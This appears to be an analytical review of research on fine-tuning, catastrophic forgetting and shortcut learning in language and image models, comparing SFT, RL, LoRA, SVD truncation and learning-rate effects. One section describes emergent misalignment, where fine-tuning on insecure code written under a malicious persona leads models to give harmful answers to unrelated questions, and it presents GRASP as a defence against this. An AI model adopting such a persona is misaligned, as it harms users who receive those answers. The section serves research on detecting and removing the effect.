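The learning rate could connect the two cases. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four billion-weight language models at a range of learning rates and compared the runs at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal features had rotated further from those of the pretrained model.

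A single weight is enough to show why. Suppose the loss has slope g at the current point and curvature h (how quickly the slope changes). A step with learning rate η moves the weight by η|g| and lowers the loss by ηg²(1 − ηh/2). The distance moved for each unit of loss removed is therefore

1 / (|g| · (1 − ηh/2))

When the learning rate times the curvature, ηh, is 0.2, the weight moves 1.1/|g| per unit of loss reduction. When ηh is 1.8, it moves 10/|g|, nine times as far for the same improvement. At 2, the step overshoots so far that the loss doesn't fall at all. A model with higher curvature, which researchers call a sharper model, has the same problem at a lower learning rate.

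Rofin and colleagues argue that language models become sharper when the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining, and that this explains overtraining. This fits OLMo-1B, whose learning rate was lower at later checkpoints. It fits the small models of Springer and colleagues less well. The learning rate fell to zero in all of those models, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, although they also spent more steps at low learning rates.

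The same SGD setting ruined web-pretrained CLIP models but left ImageNet models almost unharmed. High sharpness in the CLIP models would explain the difference, but this is a guess without measurements of their sharpness.

### Adding the later data to pretraining

If the way a model learned something affects how sensitive that learning is to fine-tuning, changing the pretraining could protect it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this with language models of 135 million and one billion weights, trained in three stages. In one sequence, the stages were general web text, text about music, and text about chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music text into the first stage. After the chemistry stage, they measured how well the model still predicted the music text.

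Mixing in music text early made almost no difference to the loss on music text right after the second stage, which ran until the model stopped improving. After the chemistry stage, however, the models trained on music text early had retained more of what they had learned, and their advantage grew with the share of music text mixed in. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a similarly poor guide to accuracy afterwards in ImageNet-RIB, where the LAION-2B model and the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg started with similar accuracy.

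Models given the music text early also trained on it more often, so the researchers ran a second test in which every model trained on it exactly once. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss on music text after the second stage but lowered that loss after the third. The broad result also held for instruction following and in the larger model. The researchers measured loss on held-out text rather than scores on tasks, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards.

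Feng and colleagues explain the effect with the same kind of linear network as Springer and colleagues, but reach the opposite conclusion about extra features. In Springer's version, the fine-tuning data activate every feature, so fine-tuning can overwrite each extra one. In Feng's version, early exposure creates features that respond only to the music text. Chemistry text doesn't activate them, so they get no gradient and don't change. Without early exposure, the network can learn music only by changing features that it also uses for general text, and training on chemistry then changes those features again.

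Whether broad pretraining protects or exposes an ability would then depend on how much the fine-tuning data overlap with the features behind it. The Stanford Cars result is hard to reconcile with this. LAION-2B contains a huge variety of images unrelated to cars, so the model should have had plenty of features that fine-tuning on car photographs would not change, yet it lost nearly all its accuracy on ImageNet's other classes. Either its features were much less separate than in the linear model, or the SGD steps were large enough to damage them anyway.

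## Instruction-tuned language models fine-tuned on data that contain a shortcut

An instruction-tuned language model has learned, after pretraining, to answer questions and follow requests. Companies often fine-tune such a model again on their own examples, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce a given answer to each prompt. Unlike BERT with a new head, the model can attempt most tasks before this fine-tuning, so researchers can compare its weights and behaviour before and after, and ask which changes come from learning the task and which from the shortcut.

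### Cutting the update down to its largest components

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and Gemma 3 with one billion) on four classification datasets. In CivilComments the shortcut is again the mention of an identity group, and in MNLI and QQP it is words shared by the two texts being compared. FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, and supported claims tend to share long stretches of text with the evidence.

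They measured reliance on the shortcut as a gap, which is the accuracy on the groups where the shortcut works minus the accuracy on the groups where it fails. To shrink it, they changed the fine-tuned weights without any further training:

1. For each weight matrix, subtract the weights before fine-tuning from those after: ΔW = W_ft − W_base.
2. Split the difference into components by singular value decomposition, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first. Component i responds to the input direction v_i and writes to the output direction u_i with strength σ_i.
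3. Keep the first k components and add them back to the base weights.

Suppose a layer has one input that measures insults and another that measures mentions of an identity group. Fine-tuning adds a weight of 3 from the first input to one unit and a weight of 1 from the second input to another unit, and both units push the prediction towards "toxic". A polite comment that mentions the group therefore gets a push of 1. Keeping only the largest component of the weight change removes that push without changing the response to insults.

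The method fails if the shortcut has the larger weight, because it then keeps the shortcut and discards the task. It also fails if both weights lead to the same unit. The update is then the single row (3, 1), which has only one component, so truncation cannot separate the two cues.

Truncation reduced the gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The reduction ranged from 23% (Gemma on MNLI) to 68% (the smallest Qwen on CivilComments), and keeping between 5% and 20% of the components gave the best results. According to the abstract, the gap on CivilComments became up to five times smaller, but a 68% reduction makes it only about three times smaller.

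Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free. The truncation itself needs no labels, but they chose how many components to keep by looking at the gap, which takes group labels to measure. Their accuracy figures also come from validation sets with balanced groups. Truncation could reduce accuracy more on data with the original mix of groups, where the shortcut is useful.

### Selective removal or a partial return to the base model

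Three controls show that the order of the components matters. Keeping the smallest components instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping random ones gave results in between. The third control, LoRA, restricts the update to a small number of components from the start. At ranks from 16 to 256, LoRA never both matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and had a smaller gap. Truncation did better than LoRA on all three models, though by less on the largest.

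A harder objection is that truncation may simply undo part of the fine-tuning. In the layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, it took the largest 73% to 78% of the components to hold 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared σ's). The top 20% can therefore hold at most about 70%, so truncating to 20% or less removes at least about 30% of the energy. The natural control would have been to average the fine-tuned weights with the base weights, as WiSE-FT does, because that also shrinks the update, but the study doesn't include it.

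In one of their experiments, the method only moved the model back toward the base model. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training data. The base model classified reviews with 88% accuracy and almost no gap. After fine-tuning, accuracy on a balanced test was 51% and the gap was 83 points, because the model relied on the marker. As they removed components, accuracy rose and the gap fell, reaching 87% and about 4 points with 5% of the components left.

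The marker left the model nothing to gain from the text during fine-tuning, although the reviews still expressed their sentiment and the base model could read it. The paper therefore overstates its case when it argues that the marker was the only signal fine-tuning could learn, so the update had no task component to keep.

On the four ordinary datasets, accuracy stayed level while the gap fell, which fits selective removal better than a partial return to the base model. But Sun and Troitskii concede that each result could be either one or a mixture of both. They call the evidence preliminary and have not examined the components directly. Truncating only some of the layers gave no consistent answer. On CivilComments, the later half of the smallest model accounted for much of the improvement, but no single part of the largest model did.

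### A shortcut in the largest component

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) instead look for the shortcut in the largest component of the fine-tuning update.

Their causal account starts with the person who compiles the dataset, whose choices determine both the task and the incidental features of the examples. In one well-known dataset, GPT-4o wrote insecure code under instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore contains both the task, insecure code, and a malicious persona, and fine-tuning cannot tell which one it should learn. A model's answer y to a prompt x depends on which persona p it adopts:

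P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a case of shortcut learning because fine-tuning on insecure code raises the probability of a malicious persona on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which the same code with an educational framing did not have this effect.

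To find the shortcut without labels, they make three assumptions. The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example. The task pushes them in many directions, because it has many subtopics. And the persona's push is much the stronger, because the pretrained model did not expect that persona with that task. Let u_S and v_S be the persona's true output and input directions, and u₁ and v₁ the directions of the largest component. Then

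|u₁ · u_S| · |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − (a term that vanishes as the dataset grows)

where a is the average strength of the persona's push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions the task covers. If the persona's push is five times as strong and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 on a large dataset. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task covers only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

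Their method, GRASP, has three stages. It fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the ordinary way, records the largest component of each matrix's update, then discards that update and fine-tunes again from the start. In the second run, it removes from each gradient g the part that lies along the recorded component:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps what it already had in that direction, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. Other methods erase the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations, which can also remove information the model needs for the task.

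| Fine-tuning data | Measure of the shortcut | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32 billion weights) | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning finance posts from Reddit (1.5 billion) | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

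The first two rows leave out incoherent answers. Including them, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code gave 59.1% misaligned answers, and GRASP still gave none. On the same data, a version that used labelled examples to find the persona did well after one epoch, but misalignment returned to 3.3% after two. The medical result rests on few cases, since 2.7% of at most 800 answers is about 20 and 0.5% is about four.

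The finance result is less impressive than it looks in the table. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice and gave a right-leaning answer with probability 0.336. Fine-tuning on these posts made the advice worse and shifted the model's political leaning. GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss in advice quality and removed just over half of the political shift.

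Both studies could be right about their own data. A persona present in every example should push the model strongly in one consistent direction, while an imperfect pattern such as word overlap may have a weaker effect. The training methods also differ: Sun and Troitskii truncated updates from full fine-tuning, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA. They also chose datasets where their assumptions seemed plausible. There are no results for either method on the other's data, and using the wrong one would preserve the shortcut and hurt performance on the task. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would have to inspect the components, or test the model where the shortcut fails, before deciding which components to remove.

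### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Truncation and GRASP both need the base model. Using small models with abilities they have built in, researchers can more easily test whether the fine-tuned weights alone still contain the original abilities. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, pretrained a small transformer on artificial strings, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In one version, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%.

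They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b often or always appeared exactly one more time than a. The shortcut is to count a and add one. The model with little pretraining on b did well only on strings with this pattern. When b had made up a larger share of pretraining, the model also did well on strings without the pattern, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings also lacked it. BERT and its successors behaved similarly on sentence inference.

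After fine-tuning, the model with little pretraining on b seemed to have lost the ability to count a. But when Jain and colleagues had used a small learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. A linear classifier could also recover the count of a from the model's intermediate layers. They call this kind of small change over an intact ability a "wrapper".

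Researchers also tested whether fine-tuning erases an ability in a model that writes children's stories. They pretrained the model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it to avoid twists, then trained it to write them again. For comparison, they trained a second model that had seen no twists in pretraining. In one fine-tuning variant, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories. The first model reached 56% after 30 training steps and 69% after 300, while the second reached 31% and 44%. The second model had caught up by 3,000 steps, but the early lead suggests that the first had kept much of the ability.

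As further support, Jain and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2023), who changed only the prompt and recovered behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. In one respect this is stronger evidence than retraining, because the model cannot relearn the ability when its weights stay fixed.

Fine-tuning does not always leave hidden abilities intact, though. When Jain and colleagues raised the learning rate from a hundredth to a tenth of the pretraining rate, the classifier read the count of a less well from the model that had seen little of b. In CLIP, too, large learning rates did damage that small ones mostly avoided. Jain and colleagues' models are also very small and have clean, separate skills, whereas abilities in a large language model may overlap much more.

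### Preference training and planted shortcuts

The training method could also affect how readily a model takes up a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

- SFT trains on the good answers alone.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.
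- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single answers marked as good or bad.

One study planted shortcuts in training sets for school arithmetic, questions about a passage, and instructions with constraints, such as a maximum sentence length. Each set had the shortcut in either 10% or 90% of its examples. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters were fine-tuned on each set and tested on ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first for the 10% sets and then for the 90% sets.

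| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: every answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Passages: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passages: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
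| Passages: the answer is never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passages: the chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: answers use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Two more instruction tasks are uninformative because most models scored close to zero on them at both levels.

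Performance fell most on questions about passages, and the drop there was largest with supervised fine-tuning. Superficial cues such as a particular word or a date made almost no difference. The large drops came when the training data covered a narrow range of answers. A model that learns to reply "no answer" to everything has a different problem from one that follows a misleading cue in the input.

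The study does not include models trained on clean data or scores from before fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much harm the 10% level did. SFT also trained for longer and at a higher learning rate (three epochs at 0.00002) than DPO and KTO (one epoch at 0.000003 or 0.000005). In arithmetic with the planted word, DPO and KTO scored more than 20 points higher than SFT, and this lead was about the same at both levels. The heavier SFT training may have damaged the models' arithmetic, which would be forgetting rather than shortcut learning.

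### Reinforcement learning on new rules

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-weight model that accepts text and images. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time, and the prompt always stated the rule. The other task was street navigation, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

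A model can do well in training by ignoring the stated rule and always counting a king as 10, a shortcut that holds in 100% of the training data. The table gives success rates on the new rules (for navigation, the share of correct steps).

| Task with new rules | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
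| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, so the very large drop in performance on text navigation must come from the SFT itself. RL also did better when the images changed. When models were trained on black cards and tested on red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

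These results have several limitations. The RL gains in the card game are only three or four points from a low base, and they depend on a checking program that lets the model revise its answer. In the text version, RL improved performance on the new rules by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts and by 0.5 when it had one. The starting model had already had a little SFT, and without it every RL run failed because the base model did not follow the instructions. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule even when RL followed.

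### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The loss on new rules could still be mostly specific to the card game. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how fine-tuning affects unrelated abilities. They used RL or SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six standard benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Because any method can look bad with the wrong settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. At equal performance on the new task, RL preserved nearly all the old abilities, while SFT substantially reduced them, most of all in mathematics.

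They then looked for a quantity that predicts the loss. The best was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers of the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on the new task:

average over new-task prompts x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

This explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. The change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, and the change in internal activations explained about 55% at most. A model can therefore forget a lot after a small change in its weights, or little after a large one, which is a problem for remedies that penalise distance from the pretrained weights.

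The choice among correct answers affects how far the training targets diverge from the base model. In the small network's task, any even digit counts as correct for a picture of an even number. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the base model gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to "9". The nearest fully correct distribution drops "9" and rescales the others to 0.83 and 0.17. Its divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If the training label is always "8", which is also correct, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

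Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that RL ends at the correct distribution nearest to the base model. (The proof and the example measure the divergence in the reverse direction, from the fine-tuned model to the base, which predicted forgetting almost as well.) RL samples answers from the model itself, so it mostly reinforces what the model would already say. SFT pulls the model towards the dataset's answers, whatever they are.

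Two experiments indicate that RL's advantage over SFT comes from the training answers. Sampling answers from the model and training only on the correct ones, with no penalty for wrong answers, worked about as well as full RL. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model caused less forgetting than RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, attributes the advantage to the same cause and proposes filtering the SFT data.

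This also helps to explain the card game. Counting a king as 10 earns the full reward in training, so the reward cannot have taught the model to read the rule. RL probably preserved the starting model's habit of reading the prompt, while SFT overwrote it. If so, RL would not protect a model against a shortcut it had already learned.

### Disputes over how much supervised fine-tuning forgets

Other studies also find that SFT can do a lot of damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities. In one case, accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) found the same trade-off in two models with three billion weights, and found that limiting how far the output distribution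 moves reduced it. That fits the account based on KL divergence.

The main dispute is over training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think. In its learning-rate experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the heavy forgetting occurred at high rates. Springer and colleagues similarly found that extra pretraining starts to do harm sooner when the fine-tuning learning rate is high.

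But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that a lower learning rate hurt instruction following more on Qwen3-14B. After one epoch of training on reasoning problems, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5% at 0.00001. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%, although by then the model did almost as well on the trained kind of problem as it did at the higher rate.

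The theory is also unsettled on whether SFT or RL forgets more. One might expect RL to forget more, because it lets a model concentrate on a few answers while SFT pushes it to cover every answer in the data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested this with simple bell curves in place of language models. SFT could forget less than RL when the starting distribution had a single peak, but RL forgot less when it had several. The researchers think several peaks better represent a language model, which has many acceptable ways to answer most prompts.
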